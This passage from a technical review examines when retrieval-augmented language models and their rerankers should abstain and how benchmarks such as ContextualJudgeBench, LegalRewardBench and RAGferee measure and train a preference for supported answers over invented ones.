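GopherCite can decline to answer when its score for an answer falls below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the filtered Natural Questions, the share of its answers that were good, meaning supported and plausible, rose from 80% to about 90%. Out of 100 questions, it gave about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones instead of 80 and 20, so the 30 abstentions removed 13 bad answers and 17 good ones. On ELI5, where the share of good answers rose from 67% to about 80%, the same number of abstentions removed about 19 bad answers and 11 good ones. Abstaining was more worthwhile on ELI5 because more of the answers were bad to begin with.

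Training a model to abstain can also make it decline many answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain. With retrieved passages, it abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable *Minecraft* questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. But Gemma 4 31B, without that fine-tuning, abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and still attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones.

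### Answers that readers cannot check

A recalled fact and an invented one can look the same. Copper horse armour in Minecraft provides four armour points, but Llama 3.3 70B's answer without documents was eight. Qwen3 32B's answer with documents was zero, on the grounds that the armour was not a recognised item. A player can find either mistake by putting the armour on a horse, but a client reading a legal brief has no similar way to check its claims.

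In law, an answer without a source may be useless even if it is right, because a court needs the authority itself. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Citing a real source is not enough either, since in 933 matters someone cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support.

Demir tested whether models abstain when the right authority is missing. Each item showed a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings (rulings on a point of law) the passage cited. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the correct choice. Six generative language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items.

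Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, abstained on 30% of the altered items. But it also abstained on 26.2% of the items that did have a right answer, while each generative model abstained on fewer than 8% of them. Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the generative models, Jev made about 129 fewer wrong picks on the altered items and more than 660 additional needless abstentions on the rest. On those figures alone, abstaining this often is better only if a wrong citation is worse than about five extra lookups, which is plausible when the citation reaches a judge.

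When models answer medical questions from memory, they can be least accurate where a mistake is most dangerous. *LABEL* (2026) tested small open models without documents on indications (the diseases a drug treats) and contraindications (the conditions in which it may do harm). Qwen2.5-7B answered 56.0% of the questions about indications correctly and 25.1% of those about contraindications. When the reference texts did not mention the fact, its accuracy fell to 39.3% for indications and 17.3% for contraindications. If a search fails because few texts state a fact, that is also a reason to distrust the model's memory, since the model learned from similar texts. Larger models presumably recall more, but this test didn't include any.

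### A supported answer can still be false

Requiring evidence does not guarantee truth. On TruthfulQA in 2022, GopherCite scored 59.3% for supported and plausible answers but only 22.2% for truthful and informative ones. Menick and colleagues measured truth in a separate task, in which raters saw the answers without their quotations, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers. The original Gopher, which showed no evidence, scored 21.2% on that measure, so learning to quote sources had barely improved truthfulness.

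On the Red Bull question, only the false answer, "wings", had a supporting quotation. GopherCite also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and supported this with a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Under the instructions, raters had to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it was false. Their comments suggest that they noticed the problem, but they accepted many of these answers.

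TruthfulQA's questions target misconceptions, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary questions. Current models are also much less likely to take a slogan literally. But the difficulty doesn't depend on the model, because people rarely write down what everyone knows, and a rule that requires a quotation favours whatever someone did write down. Such a rule counts against "It won't give you wings", which is the better answer even though it has no source.

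### Questions the documents answer only in part

Many questions have several parts, and a search may answer only some of them. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a student who asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires, and whether a 70% average is enough. If the search results cover only the first two, the system does best to answer those and say that it cannot answer the third.

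Mohammadi wrote five three-part questions of this kind and paired each with six sets of reference material, which covered one, two or all three parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each of the 30 cases five times, and a language model judged every part separately. Without instructions on how to use the material, Claude made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that instructed the models to answer only from the material and to say when it was insufficient reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. The instruction didn't cause Claude to withhold answers that the material supported, but Llama failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material covered.

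The remaining errors were subtler, such as turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5. The original judge found such unsupported additions in 2% of Claude's covered parts and 8% of Llama's, but a stronger judge put both rates near 18%. The pilot had 30 cases, all written by one person, who was also the only human to check the judge. It also counted an added claim as an error even if the claim was true, so it measured whether the models kept to the material, not whether the student was better informed.

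An instruction to abstain may work less well when the documents point towards an answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports such a failure in small models given misleading passages, and accurate but vague passages cause similar trouble. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked which specific disease a drug treats and supplied pages that named only the broader family, such as hyperlipidaemia instead of familial hyperlipidaemia. Three small models abstained 13.8 percentage points less often, after adjusting for question difficulty, than with pages that named neither the disease nor its family. About half of the extra answers were wrong, and an explicit instruction to abstain did not fix the problem. The models had to choose a specific disease or abstain, but an assistant writing freely could give the less precise but fully supported answer that the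 drug treats hyperlipidaemia, and add that the page doesn't specify the type.

### When each choice is defensible

Suppose that a right answer is worth one unit, a wrong answer costs k units, and an abstention is worth nothing. If an unsupported answer has a probability p of being right, giving it is better on average when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k / (1 + k)

Suppose a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50% when k is 1, 83% when k is 5, and 91% when k is 10. Demir uses the same three values to compare wrong citations with needless reviews, and knows of no study that has measured k for legal research. GPT-5 scored 75.5% on older facts, so answering those from memory would be justified if k is below about 3. The best score on the new *Minecraft* features was 19.8%, so answering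 from memory there would be justified only if k is below about 0.25.

A system can do better than these averages by estimating p for each question, ideally before it searches. Kale found that GPT-5's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 10 points without search and 17 points with it.

An unsupported answer doesn't need a label in small talk or when common sense is enough to judge it. Abstaining is better for questions about recent changes, exact figures and drug warnings, unless the system has found a source. It is also better when another program will act on the answer, because an AI agent may not detect that a claim has no basis, as Thakur and colleagues point out.

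Between these cases, an assistant can answer and say that it found no source. This suits stable, widely documented facts that the reader can easily check, because even an uncertain answer gives them something to look up. The assistant has to identify which claim comes from memory. Under Mohammadi's scoring rules, "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" still counts as a claim, and a reader could easily take it as one.

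A label reduces the harm of a wrong answer only if people act on it, and none of these studies tested whether they do. Li and Aral's trial gives some reason to doubt that they would, since highlighting a model's confidence lowered trust even in the passages marked as reliable. Readers who react that way would discount correct answers along with wrong ones. A label doesn't help with a legal citation, because the lawyer needs the source.

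## How do evaluators detect a preference for unsupported answers?

When a search fails and a wrong answer could do serious harm, a reranker should rank an abstention above a guess. To test this, evaluators keep the question fixed, remove the passage that answers it from the retrieved text, and check whether the reranker scores an abstention above an invented answer. They also need to run the test with the passage in place, where a supported answer should score highest, because otherwise a reranker that always favoured abstentions would get a perfect result.

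Evaluators can test a reranker by changing only the passage and keeping the answers the same. A reranker that checks evidence should then change its choice, while one that responds only to wording should not. This is more direct than inferring preferences from human votes, as Search Arena did when it estimated how much irrelevant citations helped an answer win. Unlike Sparrow's evaluation, it also doesn't rely on raters to say which messages need evidence.

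The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score:

accuracy = (number of pairs where s(c, q, r⁺) > s(c, q, r⁻)) / (number of pairs)

Here c is the retrieved context, q is the question, r⁺ and r⁻ are the better and worse answers, and s is the score. Random guessing gives 50%, so a result far below that means the scorer consistently prefers the worse answer.

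### A test built from legal questions

Franzone and colleagues built LegalRewardBench, published in September 2026, from the 100 questions on Victorian criminal law in the existing dataset Legal RAG Bench. Experts worded the questions differently from the passages that answer them, so matching words is not enough to find the answer.

Each question comes with six sets of ten passages, three with the supporting passage and three without it. The other passages, called distractors, are chosen at random, by a search method that matches words (BM25), or by a model that matches meaning (Nomic). Four models with 14 to 744 billion parameters answered every question using each of its six sets, producing 2,400 answers.

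Distractors found by either search method make the test harder. Models correctly abstained about 74% of the time with these distractors, compared with 95.0% with random passages. The resulting invented answers are mistakes the models made on their own, whereas some other benchmarks use deliberately written mistakes.

A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer as attempted, abstained or unusable, and judged the attempted ones for support, correctness and completeness. When the context contains the supporting passage, the first difference in this list decides which answer is better:

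1. An attempted answer beats an abstention.
2. A fully supported answer beats one with weaker support.
3. An answer with the correct legal conclusion beats one with the wrong conclusion.
4. A complete answer beats one that leaves out an essential condition or exception.

Support takes priority over correctness, so a supported answer with the wrong conclusion ranks above an unsupported answer with the right one. When the supporting passage is missing, abstention is the only criterion, so declining to answer ranks above any attempt.

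Comparing the four answers with each other gives six pairs per question and context, or 3,600 in total. About two thirds were ties, which the researchers discarded. The remaining 1,220 pairs break down as follows:

| Context and answers | Better answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Passage present, one answer abstains | The attempt | 610 |
| Passage missing, one answer abstains | The abstention | 347 |
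| Passage present, both attempt, support differs | The better-supported one | 169 |
| Passage present, both attempt, correctness differs | The correct one | 56 |
| Passage present, both attempt, completeness differs | The complete one | 38 |

Only the 347 pairs with a missing passage directly test whether a scorer prefers an invented answer to an abstention. A scorer that always preferred answers to abstentions would get all 347 wrong, but it would still be right on 64% of the 957 pairs that contain an abstention. Overall accuracy above 50% is therefore weak evidence that a scorer checks the documents.

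Franzone and colleagues found a clear example of this problem in another test, which supplied the relevant statute with each of 500 yes/no questions about US housing law. The small open model Ministral-8B scored 54.2%, slightly better than guessing, by almost always choosing "Yes". It was right on 100% of the questions where the answer was yes and 0.3% of those where it was no.

### How length can distort the result

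Most language models have no built-in output for scoring an answer, so researchers often use the probability that the model would have written it. A model assigns a probability to each token (word fragment) given everything before it. The usual score adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

summed score = log p(r₁) + log p(r₂) + … + log p(r_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so every extra token lowers the score. The alternative is to take the average per token:

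average score = summed score / T

In LegalRewardBench's pairs with a missing passage, the abstentions average about 12 tokens and the attempted answers about 104. Suppose that the tokens in an abstention have an average log-probability of −1.0 and those in an invented answer −0.3:

- **Summed:** the abstention scores −12 and the invented answer −31.2, so the abstention wins.
- **Averaged:** the abstention scores −1.0 and the invented answer −0.3, so the invented answer wins.

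With the summed score, the model appears to detect missing evidence, but it may only be scoring shorter text higher. That bias would worsen its results when the passage is present, because the better answers there average 94 tokens and the mistaken abstentions average 11. Averaging the score over tokens removes the automatic penalty for length, but other features of the wording still affect the result. A stock phrase such as "the context is insufficient" may get a high average simply because it is predictable.

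Franzone and colleagues used the average score for LegalRewardBench and also had a model rewrite the short answers. The model turned correct abstentions into refusals of two or three sentences, and replaced incorrect abstentions with confident answers written from general knowledge, ignoring the passages. This made the lengths more even, but the pairs that had contained incorrect abstentions now compare a supported answer with an invented one, so they can no longer detect a scorer that abstains needlessly.

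On 280 of the rewritten pairs, Ministral-8B scored 59.3% without extra training, with a 95% confidence interval of 53.4% to 64.9%. The even smaller Gemma 2 2B scored 61.8%. Both did better than chance, but these totals don't show why. If the rewriting replaced every mistaken abstention, a scorer that always preferred abstentions and guessed on all other pairs would score about 65%, while one that always preferred attempts would score about 35%.

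### Results for abstention on general questions

The clearest evidence of a preference for attempting an answer comes from ContextualJudgeBench, which reports results separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Does Context Matter?* with 2,000 response pairs in eight groups, two of which concern abstention. In the answerable group, each pair contains a good answer and an abstention written by a language model. In the unanswerable group, a language model wrote both the abstention and an invented answer. The abstentions there average 64 tokens and the invented answers 63, so length can't explain a preference for either.

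A model judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. Xu and colleagues therefore showed each pair once in each order, and counted the judge as correct only if it chose the better answer both times. A judge that guesses at random would pass this test 25% of the time.

| Judge | Answerable: chose the answer | Unanswerable: chose the abstention |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0% | 48.4% |
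| o3-mini | 95.2% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 52.0% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6% | 32.4% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 82.4% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 12.4% | 44.0% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

Of the 20 models tested, 17 did better on the answerable group. Skywork-Critic, which its developers trained specifically to compare answers, did much worse than guessing when the abstention was the right choice. Prometheus-2 had the opposite bias. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence of how strong the bias is in current models.

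Xu and colleagues suggest that judges favor answers with concrete content, and that training models as judges may have strengthened this preference. The judges did somewhat better on unanswerable questions when the prompt gave only the criterion for those questions than when it described the full ranking of criteria. Some of the errors may therefore come from applying the wrong criterion rather than failing to detect missing evidence.

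The legal study found the same preference with a different scoring method. Franzone and colleagues used general models to score answers from part of ContextualJudgeBench by summed log-probability. The models scored the good answer above the abstention in 74% to 93% of answerable pairs, but scored the abstention above the invented answer in only 20% to 36% of unanswerable pairs. Ministral-8B, for example, ranked the correct response higher in 74.4% of answerable pairs and 30.0% of unanswerable ones. Skywork-Reward-8B, a specialist reward model, chose the abstention in 2% of unanswerable pairs. Each percentage comes from only about 50 pairs, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

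Reward models did much better on another benchmark, *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which draws on answers from 24 models using six retrieval methods. Four commercial language models scored the answers. The researchers dropped prompts on which these judges disagreed and kept pairs whose average scores differed by one to two points, which left 1,485 pairs. To test abstention, they selected questions that the retrieved text didn't contain enough information to answer.

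Jin and colleagues tested 45 reward models on this part. The models scored between 51.8% and 84.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Two reward models with 70 billion parameters tied for the top score, and GPT-4o-mini came last. The researchers separately tested nine models that others had trained to answer from retrieved documents, using the probabilities these models gave to each answer. These nine scored between 44.2% and 51.6%, so learning to write answers from documents had not taught them to rank such answers.

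Skywork-Critic-70B took both tests and got 74.2% on this one, against 11.2% on ContextualJudgeBench. Part of the gap comes from the way the two studies count. Jin and colleagues averaged the results from the two orders instead of requiring both to be right. If a judge is right in both orders for 11.2% of pairs, its average is highest when it is right in exactly one order for all the rest:

11.2 + 88.8 / 2 = 55.6%

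The way Jin and colleagues chose pairs may explain the remaining difference of almost 19 points. They selected pairs by the size of the score difference, without requiring either answer to abstain. Some pairs may therefore compare a bad guess with a worse one, which is easier for a judge biased against abstentions. This means two benchmarks that both report accuracy on "abstention" can measure quite different abilities.

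### The same question with two contexts

ContextualJudgeBench took its answerable and unanswerable questions from different datasets. Contexts average 1,444 tokens for the answerable questions and 418 for the unanswerable ones, so some of the difference in results between the two groups could come from the questions or the amount of text. Using the same questions in both conditions avoids this.

In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (October 2026), Zhang, Peng and colleagues built 3,344 examples, each with one question and two contexts that differ only in the key information. For questions that depend on several facts, they replaced one of those facts with an irrelevant one. For most of the others, a language model removed or blurred the relevant details, and two postgraduate students checked the result.

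They measured over-answering, the share of questions a model attempts when the context is insufficient, and over-abstention, the share it declines when the context is sufficient. They also counted how often a model makes the right choice in both conditions:

joint accuracy = P(attempts with sufficient context and abstains with insufficient context)

A model that always answers or always abstains would be right half the time if evaluators counted each context separately, but its joint accuracy would be zero. Tossing a coin for each context would give a joint accuracy of 25%.

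Of the 39 models tested, 35 leaned clearly towards over-answering, which means attempting questions when the context is insufficient. Gemma 4 31B attempted 23.0% of the questions with insufficient context and declined 7.5% of those with sufficient context, for a joint accuracy of 69.9%. Qwen3.6-27B over-answered 27.9% of the time when it answered directly and 56.6% when it reasoned first. Unlike most models, Olmo-3-7B tended to decline too often, declining 48.4% of the questions it had enough information to answer.

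These models were writing answers, not ranking them, but the method would suit a reranker even better, because evaluators could keep the candidates fixed as well. Let a be an answer that the full context supports, and let b be an abstention. A reranker passes if

s(c⁺, a) > s(c⁺, b) and s(c⁻, b) > s(c⁻, a)

where c⁺ is the sufficient context and c⁻ the insufficient one. A score that depends only on the wording of a and b can't meet both conditions, however long or fluent either answer is. LegalRewardBench comes close to this design, since each question appears with and without its supporting passage. But its models wrote new answers for each context, so the candidates change along with the evidence.

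Zhang and colleagues showed that a model can learn to rely on a question's source instead of the evidence when deciding whether to answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on multi-step questions that always had sufficient context and single-step questions that never did. The model then over-answered 63.4% of multi-step test questions and wrongly declined 61.7% of single-step ones. When they swapped the sources in training, the model wrongly declined 95.6% of multi-step questions and over-answered 83.2% of single-step ones. A reward model trained on a similar mixture could do well on a benchmark with the same mixture without checking answers against their documents.

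### Support and plausibility in larger pools

Tests with two candidates can't show what happens when a reranker chooses from dozens. Menick and colleagues examined this with GopherCite by varying the number of drafts, N, and asking raters about the winners. They plotted the share of winners that were supported and the share that were plausible as separate curves. If plausibility rises with N while support stays level, the reranker is selecting answers that merely sound reasonable. The opposite pattern means it is selecting for evidence.

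On Natural Questions, plausibility stayed at around 90%, so the 30-point gain from choosing among 64 drafts came mostly from better support.

On ELI5, reranking traded some plausibility for support, the opposite of preferring fluent, unsupported answers. For the generator trained with reinforcement learning, plausibility fell as the pool of drafts grew, but the share of answers that were both supported and plausible rose from 46.3% with one draft to 66.9% with 16.

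The team also tested whether the level of the reward score was informative by using it to choose which questions GopherCite should decline. Declining the questions with the lowest scores improved the quality of the remaining answers more than declining those whose answers the generator gave the lowest probability. A score based only on fluency would be unlikely to do this, because most answers on Natural Questions were already plausible.

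Most of the questions used for each of these curves had a good source. To look for a preference that appears only after a failed search, evaluators would have to remove the useful pages and plot how often the reranker selects an abstention, because support would stay near zero at every pool size. If it selected abstentions less often as the pool grew, larger pools would be making it more likely to select an invented answer. Raters would also need to score fluency separately, since a plausible answer can be badly written.

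### Can evaluators trust the judge?

Most of these tests use a language model to label the answers, which can make the same mistakes as the rerankers it helps to evaluate. This risk depends on the kind of label. Franzone and colleagues had three more models label all 2,400 legal answers. The four models' labels agreed 99.9% of the time on whether an answer was an attempt or an abstention, but only 84.3% of the time on how well the passages supported an attempt.

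The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because most attempts were fully supported and judges would often agree by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement on support was 84.3%, compared with 74.7% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Kappa for distinguishing attempts from abstentions is 0.998. The labels are therefore dependable for the basic test but less so for choosing between two attempted answers. Rebuilding the preference pairs from the other judges' labels preserved the direction of 91.7% of them and reversed only 1.2%. No legal expert checked the labels, so mistakes that all four judges share would not show up.

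Mohammadi found the same pattern in the November 2026 pilot on questions that the reference material covers only in part. Mohammadi labelled samples of 30 question parts without seeing the judge's verdicts. At first, the labels matched the verdicts on 28 of 30 parts. After Mohammadi added a category for correct answers that contain an extra unsupported claim, they matched on only 18. Some disagreements were the judge's errors, some were Mohammadi's, and others were borderline, such as an answer that dropped a qualification from the source.

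Changing the judge also changed the result of the study. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge and no instruction to stay within the material, Haiku itself handled 54% of the parts correctly and Llama 3.1 8B handled 44%. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, the figures were 30% and 32%:

| Judge | Haiku's lead over Llama | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 points | 1 to 19 |
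| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −2 points | −11 to 8 |

The first interval barely excludes zero, and all the responses came from 30 cases, so the original lead was fragile. Sonnet found many more unsupported additions in both models' answers than Haiku did, which suggests that Haiku was a lenient judge in general. The increase was larger for Haiku's answers, so Haiku may also have favoured itself, but we can't separate the two explanations with these data. Someone who had used only Haiku as the judge could easily have concluded that Haiku was better.

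Evaluators can't safely rely on an automatic faithfulness score to detect this preference. Mohammadi tested RAGAS, a tool that measures what share of a response's statements the context supports. All 20 responses scored below full marks, including five that Mohammadi considered free of unsupported claims. One reason is that RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. Ranking answers by this score could therefore penalise the abstentions that the test was meant to reward.

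Having several judges vote didn't help much in ContextualJudgeBench. Xu and colleagues combined groups of three judges and found that a group rarely did better than its strongest member. Taking ten verdicts from the same judge also made little difference. Voting only cancels errors that differ from judge to judge, so it can't correct a preference that most of them share.

### From benchmark accuracy to deployed answers

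A reranker's benchmark accuracy says little by itself about how often users will see unsupported answers. Suppose that two rerankers both score 70% on a benchmark with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Reranker A gets 95% of the answerable pairs right and 45% of the unanswerable ones, while reranker B gets 70% of both. If searches fail for 10% of real questions and every choice is between the same two kinds of answer, the results are very different:

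| | Reranker A | Reranker B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented answers, share of all questions | 5.5% | 3% |
| Needless abstentions, share of all questions | 4.5% | 27% |

Which reranker is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Evaluators can't judge this from a single accuracy figure, or from a benchmark whose mix of questions differs from what users ask.

A benchmark pair for an unanswerable question always includes an abstention, but a deployed system may not have drafted one. If it has drafted several guesses, the reranker must also rank them against each other, and LegalRewardBench discards those comparisons as ties. The rule that an abstention always wins applies even when the guess is true. Zhang and colleagues found that every model they tested sometimes gave the right answer from memory when the context was insufficient, and a user might prefer that answer to an abstention.

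Jin and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark accuracy with how well they select answers. They had seven reward models choose the best of 32 answers to each of 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from MuSiQue, with two different models writing the answers. Reward models that scored higher on the benchmark's multi-step reasoning pairs also tended to choose better answers, with an average correlation of 0.80.

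This is encouraging, but seven reward models are too few for a precise estimate. A correlation of 0.80 among seven points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.97. Jin and colleagues also measured improvement by recall, or how much of the reference answer appears in the chosen one. An honest abstention would normally get no credit on that measure, so the experiment can't show whether a reranker that does well on abstention pairs will choose abstentions when a search fails.

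Franzone and colleagues likewise tested only pairs and left complete legal search systems for later work. So for abstention, the link between benchmark accuracy and the answers users see is still an assumption.

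## How can a reranker be made to prefer a supported answer, or none?

Developers can change a reward model's training pairs, its loss, or the rule that turns its scores into a choice. The best evidence so far is for changing the pairs. In two recent studies, training on a few thousand pairs whose labels depended on the retrieved text made small models much better at ranking an abstention above an invented answer.

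### Pairs that wording cannot decide

About four fifths of GopherCite's human-rated pairs came from datasets of questions with short answers, which often appear word for word on a page. A reward model can get many of those pairs right by checking whether the answer occurs in the quotation, without judging whether the quotation supports it. Menick and colleagues added 5,817 pairs from FEVER partly to make the model better at judging support. FEVER's annotators had labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to decide because Wikipedia lacked enough information.

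The team turned each claim into a question and built four kinds of pair. For the claim "Roman Atwood is a content creator", if the evidence supports it, the pairs look like this:

| Question | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that Roman Atwood is a content creator? | "Yes", with the real quotation | "No", with the same quotation |
| Is it true that Roman Atwood is a content creator? | "Yes", with the real quotation | "Yes", with random sentences |
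| Who is Roman Atwood? | The claim, with the real quotation | A denial of the claim, with the same quotation |
| Who is Roman Atwood? | The claim, with the real quotation | The claim, with random sentences |

Pairs of answers with the same wording address the most basic defect, a score that depends only on the answer's text, because neither a preference for fluency nor prior knowledge helps the model choose between them. If the answers instead share a quotation, a model that already knows who Roman Atwood is could pick the right one without reading the quotation.

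The researchers rated 50 of the constructed pairs themselves and agreed with the automatic labels 87% of the time. If that rate held throughout, about 750 pairs had doubtful labels. The published results don't separate the effects of the FEVER pairs and the human ratings, so it is unclear how much each helped.

GopherCite's designers used only supported and refuted claims. The claims that lacked enough information could have supplied questions on which abstaining is better than any answer. Pairs comparing an abstention with an answer would have matched the choice a reranker faces after a failed search. But the designers wanted a model that always answered, so they had little reason to include them.

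### Turning search queries into abstention pairs

In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) built a dataset that does include them. They started with MS MARCO, a collection of about 800,000 queries, each with ten short passages and labels showing which passages contributed to the answer. They left out the 38% of queries marked as having no answer because these would make easy abstention cases.

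Instead, the team took answerable queries and searched a separate collection of about ten million documents for each passage's source page. They relabelled a query as unanswerable if the source page of any contributing passage was missing. The other passages are often on the right subject, so a model can't detect the gap from the topic alone. Some of these labels may be wrong, since a query with two contributing passages might still be answerable with only one.

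Language models from seven families then answered a sample of the queries, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled the answers. For an answerable query, the better answer had to address the question and agree with the documents, while the worse one failed to do at least one of these. For an unanswerable query, abstaining was labelled better than any attempt to answer. Fluency was not a criterion in either case. The team also balanced how often each model's answers appeared as the better and the worse one, so that a reward model couldn't succeed by recognising a particular model's style.

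This produced 5,000 pairs, of which 4,000 were for training. Only a tenth of the pairs concerned unanswerable queries, so about 400 training pairs taught the reward models to prefer an abstention. The table compares their results on ContextualJudgeBench with those of reward models trained on general preferences. All of these models score each answer separately, so guessing gives 50%.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Answerable: chose the answer | Unanswerable: chose the abstention | Whole benchmark |
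|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-2 20B | 2,400,000 | 84.4% | 31.2% | 57.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 80,000 | 92.8% | 8.0% | 59.4% |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 80,000 | 88.8% | 23.2% | 59.7% |
| RAGferee, Qwen 2.5 7B | 4,000 | 92.8% | 66.4% | 70.0% |
| RAGferee, Mistral Nemo 12B | 4,000 | 92.0% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| RAGferee, Mistral Small 24B | 4,000 | 92.4% | 81.6% | 75.2% |

The RAGferee models gained the most on the unanswerable questions. They didn't favor abstentions across the board, since they still ranked a good answer above a needless abstention about 92% of the time.

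Coman and colleagues also say that their models surpass judges with 70 billion parameters or more, but that comparison mixes two scoring rules. Judges that compare two answers side by side had to be right in both orders. SFRJudge-70B, trained on 680,000 pairs, scored 51.4% under this stricter rule, so its average over the two orders could be as high as 75.7%, slightly above the best RAGferee model. On unanswerable questions, the same conversion gives at most 66.2% for SFRJudge-70B and 74.2% for OpenAI's o1. The two Mistral-based RAGferee models are therefore clearly better on unanswerable questions, which matter most here, even if their overall lead is uncertain.

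To test whether the documents mattered, the team trained the same models without them. Accuracy on the whole benchmark fell to between 52.3% and 56.9%, close to the level of the general reward models. The team also stopped using agreement with the documents to choose the training pairs, so the missing documents may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result suggests that a small set of clean preferences is not enough if the reward model isn't given the evidence.

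The results reversed on RAG-RewardBench, where the general reward models scored 67.3% to 74.1% and the RAGferee models 59.2% to 63.1%. When the researchers removed the documents from the benchmark, the general models lost about four points and the RAGferee models gained three to eight. Coman and colleagues conclude that RAG-RewardBench may mostly test general preferences. The general models' small loss supports this, since they could choose most of the preferred answers without any evidence. But the RAGferee models did worse with the documents than without them, which shouldn't happen to a good evidence checker. Training on one dataset may also have left them poorly prepared for other kinds of retrieved text, including the conflicting documents in this benchmark.

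More training pairs don't help with abstention if none of them concerns it. In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) built 35,000 pairs from web questions, restaurant data and news articles. OpenAI's o3-mini compared the answers in each pair on unsupported content, comprehensiveness, length and attribution, giving the first two the most weight. These criteria should teach a reward model to penalise unsupported content, but none of them covers when to abstain, and an abstention would presumably do badly on comprehensiveness.

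Human annotators agreed with 81% of o3-mini's labels in a sample of 300 pairs. On a second look, o3-mini confirmed 97.3% of its own labels, but this is weaker evidence because the prompt included its earlier verdict. RAGferee's labels have a similar weakness, because they all came from one language model and the team didn't compare them with human judgements.

### Removing length as a clue

A reward model can learn a shortcut even when the labels are correct. In the legal pairs that Franzone and colleagues built, abstentions are much shorter than attempted answers, and in most pairs containing an abstention, the attempted answer was labelled as better. A model could therefore do fairly well on these pairs by preferring the longer response, without using the passages.

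The researchers trained their models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without a separate scoring layer. For each pair, the loss is:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [Δ(r⁺) − Δ(r⁻)])

Here Δ(r) is how much training has raised the log-probability of a response, r⁺ is the better response, r⁻ is the worse one, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as Δ(r⁺) − Δ(r⁻) grows. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the better responses, so it may also raise the probability of similar bad ones. On ContextualJudgeBench, fine-tuning raised Ministral-8B's score from 56.8% to 60.3%, while DPO with the same data raised it to 72.7%.

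The researchers then balanced the lengths of the training pairs by having a model rewrite the short responses. The table shows accuracy on LegalRewardBench after training on different sets of pairs. The general pairs come from ContextualJudgeBench.

| Training pairs | Gemma 2 2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| General | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Legal, original lengths | 63.6% | 61.9% |
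| General and legal, original lengths | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Legal, balanced lengths | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General and legal, balanced lengths | 81.4% | 84.9% |

Adding the legal pairs at their original lengths gave no improvement over the general pairs alone. After balancing, the combination raised Ministral-8B to 84.9%. However, the researchers had rewritten the training and test pairs in the same way. Their instructions asked for abstentions to be professional refusals that named other sources to consult, and for invented answers to sound confident and not mention the context. A model could learn to recognise these styles, so part of the gain may come from the match between training and test rather than from balancing.

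Results on ContextualJudgeBench, whose pairs the team left unchanged, suggest that the match matters a great deal. Ministral-8B scored 73.7% there after training on the general pairs and the unbalanced legal pairs, and 72.7% with the balanced legal pairs instead. Balancing therefore brought no overall gain on this test. It may still be worthwhile for a developer whose data contains very short abstentions, but the 19-point improvement on the legal test probably overstates its value.

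The benefit of training on context-dependent pairs is better established. After this training, Ministral-8B chose the abstention in 78% of unanswerable pairs on the unchanged benchmark, up from 30%, and its accuracy on answerable pairs rose from 74.4% to 93.0%. Each figure is based on about 50 pairs, and the training data included other pairs from the same benchmark. Across the seven trained models, accuracy on unanswerable pairs ranged from 42% to 78%.

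Some of the improvement carried over to the yes/no questions about US housing law, where Ministral-8B had almost always chosen "Yes". After training, it correctly answered 60.7% of the questions whose answer was yes and 74.2% of those whose answer was no. Two Qwen models gained only two to three points on the same questions.

The researchers also read 40 pairs that the trained Ministral-8B still got wrong on ContextualJudgeBench. In 55% of them, it preferred a shorter answer that left out something essential. Another 28% involved long answers, and in some of these it chose a fluent but unfaithful response that closely followed the structure of the retrieved text. Training therefore did not fully remove the preference for fluent answers over supported ones.

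### Giving the score a zero point

A reward model trained on better answer pairs learns which of two answers to prefer, but not whether either is acceptable. GopherCite partly fixes this by having its reward model also predict whether each answer is both supported and plausible.

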